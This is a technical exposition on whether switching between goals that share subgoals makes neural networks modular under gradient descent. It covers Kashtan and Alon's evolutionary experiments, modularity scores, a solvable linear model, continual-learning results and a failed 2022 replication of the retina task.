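# Do goals that vary in a modular way make gradient-trained networks modular? The replication experiments

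## The original finding and what a gradient-descent replication must show

A system is modular if its parts fall into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Organs, protein domains and the signalling pathways of cells are modular. Networks evolved in computer simulations usually are not, and biologists have long looked for the reason. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon offered an explanation in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*: simulated evolution does produce modular networks if the goal keeps changing and the successive goals share the same subgoals.

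The original experiments used a genetic algorithm, a kind of trial and error modelled on natural selection. Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent, which works quite differently. Only a few small experiments have directly tested whether changing goals also make gradient-trained networks modular.

### Networks and two ways of training them

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer before it and multiplies each one by a number, the weight of that connection. It adds up the products, adds its own constant (the threshold, or bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. A large weight means a strong influence, and a weight of zero means no connection. Training a network means finding weights that make the last layer give the right answers. The loss measures how wrong the answers are.

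Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight w, how steeply the loss L rises as that weight rises, and then moves the weight a little the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes all these slopes in a single backward pass through the layers.

A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate networks without using gradients. It scores each one on how well it does the task, and this score is called its fitness. It makes more copies of the fitter networks, randomly mutates the copies, and repeats the cycle. Each cycle is called a generation.

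### The experiments of 2005

Kashtan and Alon's training regime, called modularly varying goals (MVG), switches every so often between goals that combine the same subgoals in different ways. The comparison regime uses one fixed goal throughout.

Their first task was a logic circuit with four binary inputs. The building block was the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise; engineers can assemble any logic function from such gates. The two goals were

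G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals need the same two XORs, and only the final operation differs. The goal switched every 20 generations. Nothing in the circuit's input marked which goal was in force, so a circuit that suited G₁ simply began to score worse once G₂ took over.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports a typical pair of outcomes. With G₁ as a fixed goal, evolution produced a compact, non-modular circuit of 10 gates. With switching goals, it produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules: one for each XOR, and a third that computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal. The modular circuit was slightly bigger than it had to be for either goal. At each switch, mutations rewired only a few connections.

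The second task, called the retina task, applied the idea to neural networks. The input is a picture of eight black or white pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each half count as objects, and the list of patterns differs slightly between the halves. One goal is "L and R", where the output should be positive only if there is an object on each side. The other is "L or R", where one object is enough. There are only 256 possible pictures, so every round of scoring can include all of them.

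The networks had four layers and evolved in a population of 600, which Kashtan and Alon divided into islands. Every 10 generations, they copied the 50 best networks on each island to all the other islands, where the copies replaced networks that selection had eliminated.

A later rerun is a good guide to the size of such a network. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks on the retina task with mutations that were essentially the same as in 2005. Each network had eight inputs, three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of at most 8, 4 and 2 units, and one output unit, so it could have up to 106 connections and 23 thresholds. Each weight was −2, −1, 1 or 2. In every generation, a network had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and its weights and thresholds could also change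 slightly.

Clune and colleagues ran each condition 50 times. At its strongest, switching between goals produced about as much modularity as their own proposed method, a connection cost under a fixed goal. The MVG effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly. A second group has therefore found support for the effect on the retina task, though again with an evolutionary algorithm.

### What Q and Qm count

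The usual measure of modularity is a score called Q. A program divides the units into groups and looks at how much of the network's wiring stays inside them. Let L now stand for the total weight of all connections (it is no longer the loss), l_s for the weight of the connections inside group s, and d_s for the weight of all connection ends that sit on units of group s, so that a connection inside the group counts twice. Then

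Q = Σ_s [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ]

The first term is the share of connection weight that lies inside the group. The second is the share that would lie there if someone cut every connection in the middle and joined the loose ends at random. The program searches for the grouping with the highest total, which is the network's Q.

If a network has 20 connections of equal weight, with 9 inside each of two groups and 2 between them, each group has half of the connection ends and Q = 2 × (9/20 − 1/4) = 0.4. Q rises to 0.5 if each group has 10 connections inside it and none run between them, and is 0 if every unit is in a single group.

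A raw Q is hard to interpret, because the program picks the best grouping out of very many. Even random wiring has some grouping that looks better than chance, especially when the network is small and sparse. Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled the score:

Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average Q of randomised networks in which each unit keeps its original number of connections, and Q_max is the highest Q such a network could have. A network with a Qm of 0 is no more modular than chance, and the maximum Qm is 1. In the 2009 work, non-modular networks scored around 0 and modular networks typically scored above 0.2.

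Modularity is harder to measure in networks trained by gradient descent. A genetic algorithm adds and deletes whole connections, so one can count those that remain. Gradient descent on its own hardly ever brings a weight to exactly zero, so a network that starts fully connected stays fully connected. Counting connections would then give all trained networks of the same shape the same Q. The score has to use the sizes of the weights instead, and the ways of doing this have their own weaknesses.

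Q also measures only structural modularity, which is a property of the wiring. Functional modularity means that separate groups of units each carry out or respond to one subgoal, whatever the wiring looks like. Clune and colleagues checked for both by testing whether the best grouping put the left and right pixels in different groups, and whether some unit inside the network gave the perfect answer for the left side and another for the right. A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* found that, in its experiments, only extreme levels of structural modularity produced functional modularity.

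### Why the result drew interest

The 2005 result is important because of the contrast between conditions, which Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) describe in their review, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. Under fixed goals, circuits did not become modular, and those that started out modular quickly lost their modularity. Goals that varied in a modular way produced modularity, but goals that varied at random did not, so change alone is not enough. The modules also matched the subgoals, although the algorithm had no information about what the subgoals were.

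Evolution was also faster under MVG, contrary to what one would expect. Kashtan and colleagues report that populations reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when the goal changed than when it stayed fixed, and that the advantage was larger for harder goals.

The result became known among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, through John Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity*, which draws on a chapter of Alon's textbook. Wentworth summarizes the result as modularity in the system evolving to match modularity in the environment. He gives the example of animals, which face new food and new terrain more or less independently and have separate organs for digestion and movement. By contrast, the demands on a ribosome, which builds proteins in a cell, hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their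 own. Wentworth notes that he has not seen quantitative evidence. Clune and colleagues similarly caution that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they do so often enough to matter.

Researchers who later tried to apply MVG to machine learning noted in *Introduction*, the opening post of their project, that the papers they had found proposing MVG never properly defined a modular change of environment. This matters little for the logic and retina tasks, because their subgoals are easy to identify. For other tasks, people could disagree about whether a given set of goals varies in a modular way.

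### What has to change, and what has to stay

Gradient descent cannot train the evolved networks as they stand. In the 2013 version, each unit applies the function tanh(20x), which is very nearly a step from −1 to 1. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, its slope is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so backpropagation would pass back almost no gradient. The weights are also limited to four whole numbers, so they cannot change in small steps. A replication therefore needs continuous weights and a less steep activation function. Using continuous weights is probably harmless, since Clune and colleagues got qualitatively the same main results with real-numbered weights.

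The loss of the population is more serious. In a population, networks that readapt quickly after a switch leave more descendants than networks that readapt slowly, and modular networks readapt quickly. Gradient descent normally trains one network, so this competition is absent. If the competition produces the modules, there is little reason to expect them from gradient training. But Kashtan and Alon also suggested that many goal changes guide a population towards a region of network space where good solutions to each goal lie close together. A single network could drift there too, and in the linear model of 2009, simple gradient ascent does produce modularity.

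As in the original experiment, the goals must share subgoals and differ in how they combine them. The network should also have no input that marks the current goal, because the 2005 circuits had none. The result then needs a baseline for comparison.

| Training run | What the network trains on | What a difference from MVG would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | One goal, for the same total number of updates | The effect of having several goals |
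| Joint training | The average loss of all goals, at every step | The effect of switching between them |
| Unrelated goals | Goals without common subgoals, at the same switching interval | The effect of the shared subgoals |

The fixed-goal run is essential, but equalizing training takes care, because a network that splits its time evenly between two goals gets only half as much training on each. Experimenters should run each goal on its own for the full number of updates. They should also check that all the networks solve their tasks before comparing modularity, since a network that has learned nothing can have any Q.

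Joint training is easier to overlook. If the goals switch very fast, each weight moves a little for one goal and then a little for the other, and many such moves add up to roughly a step on the average of the two losses. Kashtan and colleagues use this limit in their proofs. A rise in modularity under fast switching might therefore come from training on both goals at once rather than from the switching.

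Evidence from simulated gene networks makes this worry plausible. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, found that modularity can increase after selection for new patterns of gene activity, even though they presented the target patterns together instead of alternating them. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, a normalised modularity score (on a different scale from Qm) averaged −0.16 under selection for one pattern and 2.46 under selection for two. In the simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target pattern switched back and forth, but modularity did not rise for any combination of parameters. That model differed from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's in other ways, including how it represented genes, so one cannot attribute this result to alternation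 alone.

On the 2005 tasks, joint training gives a network with one output conflicting targets for some inputs. Let a and b be the answers to the two subgoals, each 0 or 1. The goals a AND b and a OR b differ whenever exactly one of a and b is 1, which happens for 8 of the 16 inputs in the logic task. If the loss is squared error, the network's best output is the mean of the two targets, which is always (a + b)/2 because (a AND b) + (a OR b) = a + b. Joint training would then amount to training on a new fixed goal, the average of the two subgoals, which is easier to split into parts than either original goal. An experimenter can avoid this by adding a separate output for each goal or an extra input that marks the goal, but either change alters the network being tested.

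A replication must also test several switching intervals, because 20 generations don't correspond to any particular number of gradient steps. Very short intervals approach joint training, while very long ones let the network settle on each goal as though it were fixed. A null result at one interval is therefore weak evidence about the others.

A penalty on connections can produce modules even when the goal doesn't vary. Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "L and R" and found a median Q of 0.18 when selection favoured only performance, and 0.42 when it also favoured short connections. Any such penalty must therefore be the same in every run. This includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and which many people add to gradient training by habit.

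A replication also needs many seeds, meaning repeat runs from different random starting points. In their experiments, the left and right pixels ended up in different groups in only 56 per cent of runs with the connection cost, and in none without it. At that 56 per cent rate, three runs would all miss the split about one time in twelve, and someone who had made only those three would report that the method fails.

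### Direct tests and near relatives

A direct test trains networks by gradient descent, switches between goals with common subgoals, and compares the modularity of the trained networks with that of networks trained on a fixed goal. Much of the work that people cite on this question lacks one of these elements. The 2013 retina experiments and the gene-network experiments have a suitable task, but their networks were not trained by gradient descent. Other experiments use gradient descent but train the network on one unchanging task with separable parts. If that network becomes modular, the result is evidence about gradient descent and modular tasks, and it might even make MVG look unnecessary, but it cannot show that varying the goals has any effect.

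Direct tests differ in how closely they follow the original 2005 work. Training a small feedforward network (one whose connections all run from input towards output) on the retina task is about as close as gradient descent can come. Training a large network on image classification keeps the principle of modularly varying goals but changes nearly everything else, so when the effect fails to appear there, the optimiser is only one of several possible causes.

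## A solvable model of gradient training under switching goals

The 2005 simulations were too complicated for anyone to work out on paper why the circuits became modular. In 2009 Kashtan and colleagues published a model simple enough to solve exactly. In it, a single set of weights, rather than a population, climbs the slope of a fitness function. They call this hill-climbing and mean it as a simplified picture of evolution, but the equations are those of gradient descent on a squared loss. The model therefore also shows what gradient training does under MVG in about the simplest possible network.

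### The model

The network is a single matrix A, a table of weights with N rows and N columns. It turns an input vector v, a list of N numbers, into the output vector Av, in which each number is a weighted sum of the inputs. It has no hidden layer and no thresholds. A goal is a short list of input vectors, each with the output it should produce. If the inputs form the columns of a matrix V and the desired outputs form the columns of U, the fitness of A, which Lorenz and colleagues write out in the same form, is

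F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. F₀ is the highest possible fitness, the last term is the squared error, and the middle term charges for large weights. The number ε is small, because getting the output right should count for more than keeping the weights small.

The weights change at a rate proportional to the slope of F. Climbing F is the same as descending ‖AV − U‖² + ε‖A‖², a squared loss with weight decay. Gradient descent with small steps follows almost the same path. Kashtan and colleagues got similar results when they replaced hill-climbing with a genetic algorithm. In this model, then, modules don't depend on competition within a population.

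A matrix is modular here if it is block-diagonal, meaning that its non-zero weights form square blocks along the diagonal. Each group of outputs then depends only on its own group of inputs. A goal is modular if some block-diagonal matrix satisfies it, and goals vary modularly if a single block-diagonal matrix satisfies all of them, exactly or nearly.

### Two goals in two dimensions

The next example has N = 2 and two new goals. G₁ requires the output (1, 1) for the input (1, 1), and G₂ requires the output (1, −1) for the input (1, −1). The identity matrix, which copies every input to the matching output, satisfies both goals and is modular.

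Each row of A learns independently of the other. Call the first row (a, b). It produces the first output, so G₁ requires a + b = 1. The modular row (1, 0) meets this requirement, but so do (0.5, 0.5), (−3, 4) and every other point on a line. The weights move according to

da/dt = −2(a + b − 1) − 2εa

db/dt = −2(a + b − 1) − 2εb

Adding and subtracting these two equations separates a fast motion from a slow one. With s = a + b and d = a − b,

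ds/dt = 4 − 2(2 + ε)s

dd/dt = −2εd

The sum s approaches a value just under 1 at the rate 2(2 + ε), so about 2 per cent of the gap is left after one unit of time. The difference d shrinks towards zero at the much slower rate 2ε. If ε = 0.01, d takes about 35 time units to halve. The row ends at a = b = 1/(2 + ε), which is very nearly (0.5, 0.5).

A fixed goal therefore gives a non-modular network. Under G₁ the two inputs are always equal, so the data don't determine which of them should drive the first output. Weight decay favors splitting the weight evenly between them, because the penalty is then (0.25 + 0.25)ε = 0.5ε, compared with ε when all the weight is on one input.

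Under G₂ the requirement is a − b = 1, so d goes quickly to about 1 and s decays slowly, the reverse of what happens under G₁. Suppose training starts at (0, 0) with G₁, and ε is small enough to ignore for now. The row first moves to (0.5, 0.5). When the goal switches to G₂, the difference rises from 0 to 1 while the sum stays at 1, which takes the row to (1, 0). When G₁ returns, a + b is already 1, so the row stays there. The second row goes from (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), so one pass through the two goals produces the identity matrix.

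Kashtan and colleagues describe this as a kind of memory. Neither goal alone is enough to determine the modular solution, but the weights store what G₁ required in s, and training on G₂ barely changes s.

Kashtan and colleagues also use the two rates to explain why evolution was faster under MVG. With a fixed goal, settling takes a time of about 1/ε, because the weights move slowly along the line of solutions. When the goals switch, every direction is steep under one goal or the other, and settling takes about one time unit. This speed-up is weaker than the one in the logic circuits, where fixed-goal populations were slow to find a perfect solution at all. In the linear model, a fixed-goal network also gets its output right within about one time unit, and only takes longer to reach the weights with the lowest penalty. Kashtan and colleagues note that the model has none of the plateaus and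 local peaks that make harder tasks slow.

### How long each goal can last

The slow motion sets an upper limit on the switching interval. While G₁ is in force, d decays, and if G₁ lasts long enough the row slides back to (0.5, 0.5) before G₂ can correct it. Kashtan and colleagues put the limit at about 1/ε. Solving the equations for ε = 0.01, where the limit is 100 time units, gives these values once the switching has gone on for a while:

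| Switching interval (time units) | First row at the end of a G₁ phase | First row at the end of a G₂ phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.98, 0.01) | (0.98, −0.01) |
| 10 | (0.90, 0.09) | (0.90, −0.09) |
| 100 | (0.56, 0.43) | (0.56, −0.43) |
| 1,000 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, −0.50) |

With a gradient step size of 0.1, ten steps make one time unit, so the limit is roughly 1,000 steps per goal. Modularity declines gradually as the interval between switches grows, and switching goals about every 100 steps already leaves a visible stray weight.

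The result also depends on when modularity is measured. Even at an interval of 1,000, the row passes close to (1, 0) within about one time unit of each switch and then drifts away, so the network would look modular just after a switch but not at the end of the phase.

The same drift destroys the modules once the switching stops. With the goal held at G₁, a modular row moves along the line a + b = 1, and its first weight is (1 + e^(−2εt))/2 after time t. Kashtan and colleagues also show this in a three-dimensional version of the model. They fixed the goal after a matrix had become modular under MVG, and the average Qm over 20 different goals fell, typically over a time of about 1/ε.

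Weight decay causes all of this loss. If ε were zero, the modular row would stay where it was permanently, and an interval of any length would work. (Noise in nonlinear networks is a separate matter.) This complicates the design of a replication, because weight decay is usually added to keep networks simple, but here it makes the wiring denser.

The switching interval has a lower limit when the goals share their module structure but need slightly different modules. In one example, the first output should equal the first input under one goal and 1.1 times the first input under the other. The weights become modular and then move back and forth between two modular matrices a distance η = 0.1 apart. To adapt almost fully to each goal, they need an interval longer than about η/r, where r is the rate at which the weights climb (1 in the units used above). Faster switching makes the network adapt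 less fully but has little effect on whether it is modular, because the weights settle on a compromise between two nearly identical modular matrices.

### More dimensions and random goals

The two-dimensional case is a little too easy, as Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge, because every goal of this kind is modular when N = 2. Their main example has three inputs, three outputs and two input–output pairs per goal. The first output should copy the first input, and the other two should be the sum and the difference of the other two inputs. Two pairs don't determine three weights, so a fixed goal again leaves a line of solutions for each row. Under a fixed goal, the weights move slowly along these lines to a dense matrix whose squared weights add up to about 3.7. Under MVG they end at the modular matrix, whose squared weights add up to 5. The modular solution therefore needs larger weights overall,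 just as the modular logic circuits of 2005 needed an extra gate.

In general, a goal with k pairs in N dimensions leaves N − k slow directions with rate 2ε. If all the goals together contain N independent inputs, no slow direction remains, and the weights converge quickly to the one matrix that satisfies every goal.

That requires a matrix that solves both goals. For two goals drawn at random, one almost never exists, because in three dimensions the two lines of solutions pass each other without meeting. The weights then move back and forth around the place where the lines come closest, which is a poor solution to both goals. Kashtan and colleagues call this outcome confusion. It reproduces the 2005 finding that random variation doesn't produce modules, but only because the network can't solve the tasks.

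### Joint training gives the same answer

Nothing in the two-dimensional example depends on the goals taking turns. The average of the two squared errors for the first row is

½(a + b − 1)² + ½(a − b − 1)² = (a − 1)² + b²

With the weight-decay term added, the minimum is at a = 1/(1 + ε) and b = 0. Joint training leads directly to a modular row, which is slightly cleaner than the one switching produces because b is exactly zero.

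Kashtan and colleagues use this equivalence in their general proof and solve the averaged problem, which is ridge regression on the combined input–output pairs from all goals. They also prove that the blocks of the final matrix match the blocks in the table of correlations between inputs and outputs across those pairs. The modules therefore come from correlations in the combined data, and a network trained on all the data at once would develop the same ones.

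Real gradient descent takes steps of a finite size, so the equivalence is only approximate. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, worked out the first correction. For one step of size h on the loss L₁ followed by one on L₂, the weights follow the gradient of

L₁ + L₂ + (h/4)(‖∇L₁‖² + ‖∇L₂‖²)

together with an extra push of (h/2)[∇L₁, ∇L₂]. The added terms in the loss favour flat regions. The bracket in the push, called a Lie bracket, measures how much the order of the two steps matters, and it is zero if they could change places without any effect. This bracket is the part that a single averaged loss cannot reproduce. In the example with G₁ and G₂ it almost vanishes, since G₁ acts on s and G₂ acts on d; what is left is proportional to ε.

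Dherin's calculation covers one step per goal. For longer intervals, the theory of continual learning, which studies networks trained on one task after another, has results for other linear models. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, studied a linear classifier that cycles repeatedly through its tasks, taking K gradient steps on each. If one classifier can get every task right, the direction of the weights converges to that of the joint solution with the widest margin between the classes, as it does when training on all the data at once. This happens even though training on each task alone pulls the weights in a different direction. If no classifier fits everything, cyclic training still converges to the minimum of the joint loss. The first result requires a step size below a bound that shrinks in proportion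 to 1/K, so it doesn't cover intervals that are long in training time (the number of steps times the step size).

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, took the opposite extreme and trained a linear model to convergence on each task in turn, without weight decay. Each round of training moves the model's weights to the nearest point that solves the current task. If some point solves all the tasks, training never moves the weights further from it, and repeated cycles through the tasks bring them closer. Weights that start at zero approach the smallest weights that solve every task.

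How fast the weights reach the shared solution depends on the angle between the inputs of the two tasks. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, which is why a single pass was enough. If the two inputs are only 10 degrees apart, each switch leaves 98.5 per cent of the remaining distance, so the distance takes about 45 switches to halve. The loss is low throughout, because at a distance D from the shared solution, the squared error on the task that the network isn't training on is only about 0.03D², for inputs of length 1. Evron and colleagues prove this contrast in general. They bound the average loss on past tasks after a given number of cycles, whatever the tasks, but show that the approach to the shared solution can be arbitrarily slow. An experimenter who stops training when the loss is low on every goal may therefore stop long before the weights reach their final values.

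For linear networks and goals that one matrix can satisfy, switching is therefore an indirect form of joint training. In the 2009 model, a control run with joint training would be as modular as the MVG run, so the whole effect would be attributed to having several goals.

### A shared map that isn't modular

Suppose we keep the goals' inputs but change the target outputs. For the first component, let the target be 1.4 for the input (1, 1) and −0.2 for the input (1, −1). Starting from (0, 0), training on the first goal moves the row to (0.7, 0.7), and training on the second then moves it to (0.6, 0.8). This row satisfies both goals, and training reaches it as fast as it reached (1, 0). But the row is not modular, because the first output depends heavily on both inputs.

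Kashtan and colleagues mention such cases, which are rare among randomly chosen goals in higher dimensions because the lines of solutions seldom meet. When the lines do meet away from the axes, switching speeds up learning without creating modules. In two dimensions, nearly all pairs of lines cross, so this is the normal outcome for a random pair of goals.

Gradient descent on this loss finds whatever map the goals share, whether or not it is modular. Under MVG the shared map is block-diagonal because the experimenter chose goals that a block-diagonal matrix satisfies. This confirms only in a narrow sense that networks pick up the modularity of their environment, since ordinary regression would give the same result. The model can't test the harder claim that a network able to compute the shared map in several ways will learn a modular way of doing so. In a single matrix the map and the wiring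 are the same thing, so there is only one way to compute each map.

### Adding a second layer

Give the network a hidden layer and the map becomes a product, W₂W₁, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units and W₂ the weights out of them. Suppose again that the goals share the identity map. One solution is for both layers to be identity matrices, so that each input has its own hidden unit and its own output. Another is to let W₁ rotate the input by 45 degrees and let W₂ rotate it back:

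W₁ = [(0.71, −0.71); (0.71, 0.71)]

W₂ = [(0.71, 0.71); (−0.71, 0.71)]

The second network computes exactly the same function as the first, but each of its hidden units mixes both inputs. When Q is calculated from the absolute values of the weights, as is usual for scores of this kind, it is 0.5 for the first network and 0 for the second.

Weight decay penalizes the two equally, because the squared weights add up to 4 in both cases. More generally, any rotation R of the hidden layer, which replaces W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, leaves the loss and the weight-decay term unchanged. If the starting point is rotated, gradient descent follows the same path, rotated. If the starting weights are independent draws from one bell curve per layer, as is common, then all rotations of the starting point are equally likely, and so are all rotations of the final network. Exactly modular wiring therefore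 has probability zero. With two hidden units and weight decay, the network would by chance land within 5 degrees of a modular arrangement about one time in nine.

Switching the goals changes none of this, because each goal's loss depends only on the product W₂W₁. Once the network has a hidden layer, the 2009 result therefore holds for the overall map but not for the wiring. The argument depends on linear hidden units and plain gradient descent. Nonlinear units break the symmetry, and so does a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, because that sum would be 4 for the modular network and about 5.7 for the rotated one. But such a penalty is a connection cost, and it would favour the modular network under a fixed goal too.

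Simulated evolution has the same difficulty. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) evolved pairs of matrices whose product had to equal a fixed goal. They point out that when the goal is the identity, any invertible matrix and its inverse are a solution, so modular pairs are a vanishingly small part of the solutions. When mutations added random numbers to the weights, their populations of 500 solved the task with dense matrices. Both matrices became diagonal when mutations instead multiplied the weights by random numbers, even though the goal never changed. Multiplication changes a weight near zero very little, so the weight tends to stay there. Like the additive mutations, a gradient step adds something to each weight, but the comparison is loose because the step is not random.

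A hidden layer doesn't make the overall map more modular under a fixed task either. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) solved the training of linear networks exactly for a family of datasets in which each input has two parts. One part is a pattern of bits that many examples partly share, and the other is a marker unique to the example. The outputs have the same two parts. A network could compute the output bits from the input bits alone, but the markers also predict them. In every dataset of the family, a fully connected network trained by gradient descent used both. The two parts stayed separate only in networks built with two separate streams, one for the bits and one for the markers. The cause resembles the one under G₁ alone, where two inputs that always rose and fell together ended up sharing the weight. Jarvis and colleagues didn't vary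 the goals, so their result doesn't show whether goals that break the link between bits and markers would help.

### Goals that contradict each other

G₁ and G₂ never require different outputs for the same input, because they have no inputs in common. In the original tasks, however, AND and OR require different outputs for some inputs, so a network without a signal for the current goal can't satisfy both.

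Kashtan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model. They write that a linear system can solve the varying goals when it gets them all at once, but nonlinear systems can't. It seems more accurate to attribute the difference to whether the goals conflict. A nonlinear network could learn several goals at once if they didn't conflict, and a linear one fails if they do. Suppose that for the input (1, 1), G₁ requires a first output of 1 and a conflicting goal requires 0. Then a + b swings between 1 and 0, while neither goal affects a − b, which decays to zero. With very fast switching, the row settles near (0.25, 0.25). The old goal leaves no trace to guide the weights, so the memory that produced the modules is gone. Kashtan and colleagues think that a similar memory is likely in nonlinear systems, but the model can't show it for goals like AND and OR.

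In the logic circuits, evolution got round the conflict by keeping the two XOR modules and rewiring the part that combined them. A gradient-trained counterpart would need some weights that hold still across switches and others that change quickly. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, analysed a network of this kind. Its output is

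y = c₁B₁x + c₂B₂x

where B₁ and B₂ are weight matrices and the gates c₁ and c₂ are single numbers that turn each matrix up or down. Gradient descent trains the matrices and the gates together. Two tasks alternate in blocks, they demand different outputs for the same input, and the network gets no label for the current task.

With ordinary training, both matrices adapted to whichever task was current, and each switch overwrote what they had learned. The outcome changed when the gates learned faster than the matrices and a penalty kept the gates positive and their total size close to 1. The network still overwrote its weights during the first few blocks. Then each matrix specialised in one task, and after a switch the network mostly changed its gates. Sandbrink and colleagues trace this to a feedback loop. Once the matrices differ a little, the error after a switch makes the gates differ too.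 Only the matrix in use then learns much from the error, which makes the matrices differ more.

Fast gates also preserve what the matrices have learned. In the exact solution for a fully specialised network, specialisation falls to 0.71 of its full value halfway through a switch if the gates change as fast as the weights, but only to 0.97 if the gates change ten times faster.

For the same total amount of training, longer blocks between switches made the matrices more specialised, the opposite of the effect in the 2009 model. Very short blocks come close to joint training, which here means training on an average that satisfies neither task. Experiments with two conflicting goals could therefore miss an effect by switching too fast, whereas the 2009 model implies a risk only from switching too slowly.

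Specialisation does not require separate gates. An ordinary fully connected two-layer linear network also developed specialised groups of hidden units when Sandbrink and colleagues gave its second layer a faster learning rate and a similar penalty. Without the penalty, the network kept overwriting its weights.

These experiments resemble the conflict between AND and OR more closely than anything in the 2009 model does, but they aren't a direct test of MVG. The alternating tasks were random maps with unrelated outputs, so there were no common subgoals for a module to match, and the specialised matrices correspond to whole tasks. Tasks with shared parts came only afterwards. In one test, Sandbrink and colleagues gave each row of the matrices its own gate and then built new tasks from rows of the old ones. The specialised network learned the new tasks quickly, unlike the one that had kept overwriting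 its weights.

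## The failed repeat of the retina experiment

In the 2009 linear model, switching between goals produces modules when a single modular matrix, or two nearly identical ones, can satisfy the goals. The two retina goals conflict more sharply, because "L and R" and "L or R" require opposite answers for every picture with an object on only one side. The one direct attempt to repeat the retina experiment for AI research failed. It used simulated evolution, like the original, rather than gradient descent, so it is evidence about how robust the 2005 result is, and only indirectly about gradient training.

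Callum McDougall's series of posts *Selection Theorems* (2022) collects the work that he, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague named Avery did on the causes of modularity. They began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects, with Wentworth as their mentor, and continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. When they reported the failed repeat, they had worked part-time on the whole project for about ten weeks.

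### What the team did

The team copied the retina task from 2005, either keeping the goal fixed at "L and R" or switching it every few rounds of training. Their networks had fewer than twenty units, and they measured modularity with Qm.

The team knowingly changed the selection strategy, the rule for choosing which networks become parents. Kashtan and Alon's rule was specific and fairly elaborate. The team used a simpler one, tried several variants, and saw no reason why the exact rule should affect modularity. They also found the 2005 paper hard to follow in places because its conventions are now out of date.

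The networks were non-modular under both the fixed goal and switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, the selection strategy and the population size made no difference. The team wrote that the replication had "mostly failed" and that they were working on a more exact one.

The text of their account doesn't give Qm values, the number of runs, the switching interval or the final accuracy. Without the Qm values and the number of runs, readers can't tell how large an effect the experiment could have missed. It is also unclear, without the accuracy, whether the networks under switching goals learned the task at all. If they didn't, the result isn't evidence for or against MVG.

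The team didn't attempt the logic-circuit experiment, because the neural-network one was easier to implement. Their failure therefore doesn't bear on the logic-circuit half of the 2005 evidence. They later invited readers to try that experiment, and mentioned that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it. None of the five posts in the series is devoted to an exact repeat of either experiment, and nobody else seems to have published one.

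The team argued that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested shouldn't depend on small changes in the set-up. That is fair, but the selection strategy probably didn't cause the failure. Clune and colleagues also used a different algorithm, in which each parent was the better of two networks drawn at random from a population of 1,000, and they found an MVG effect on the retina task. So the effect doesn't need the exact selection strategy of 2005.

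The switching interval is a more likely cause. Summarizing earlier work, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) write in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that the MVG effect appears only at certain frequencies of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. For the claim about frequencies, they cite the 2013 retina experiments, which two of them had helped to run, so this is not independent confirmation. For the claim about network types, they cite a study by Høverstad on noise and modularity and two papers on HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a compact formula for generating all the weights instead of evolving each weight separately.

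The 2022 team didn't list the switching interval among the settings they varied. If they used only one interval and it was a bad one, that alone could explain the result.

### Tuned networks or a failed search

Before the experiment, the team had worked out why switching goals should produce modules. They called a change of goal modular if some network that solves the old goal can be made to solve the new one by changing only the weights of a single module. If that module holds a tenth of the weights, a modular network has to adjust only that tenth after a switch. A non-modular network may have to adjust nearly all of its weights, so it should adapt more slowly.

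After the failure they saw a gap in this argument. Among the many tangled networks that solve a task, a few may need even less change than a modular one for one particular switch. Nothing favours these few under a fixed goal, but repeating the same switch many times may select for them. On this view, modules help with changes that are new to the network, while alternating between the same two goals favours a network tuned to that one switch.

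The team took some support for this from the 2013 study. Clune and colleagues evolved networks under one goal until they were perfect, and then switched the goal once. Networks evolved with a connection cost, which were mostly modular, needed a median of 3 generations to adapt from "and" to "or", while those evolved without it needed 65. In the other direction the medians were 12 and 222.5. Since neither group had met the new goal before, neither could have become tuned to the switch. (The connection cost stayed in force after the switch for the first group, so modularity is not the only difference between them.)

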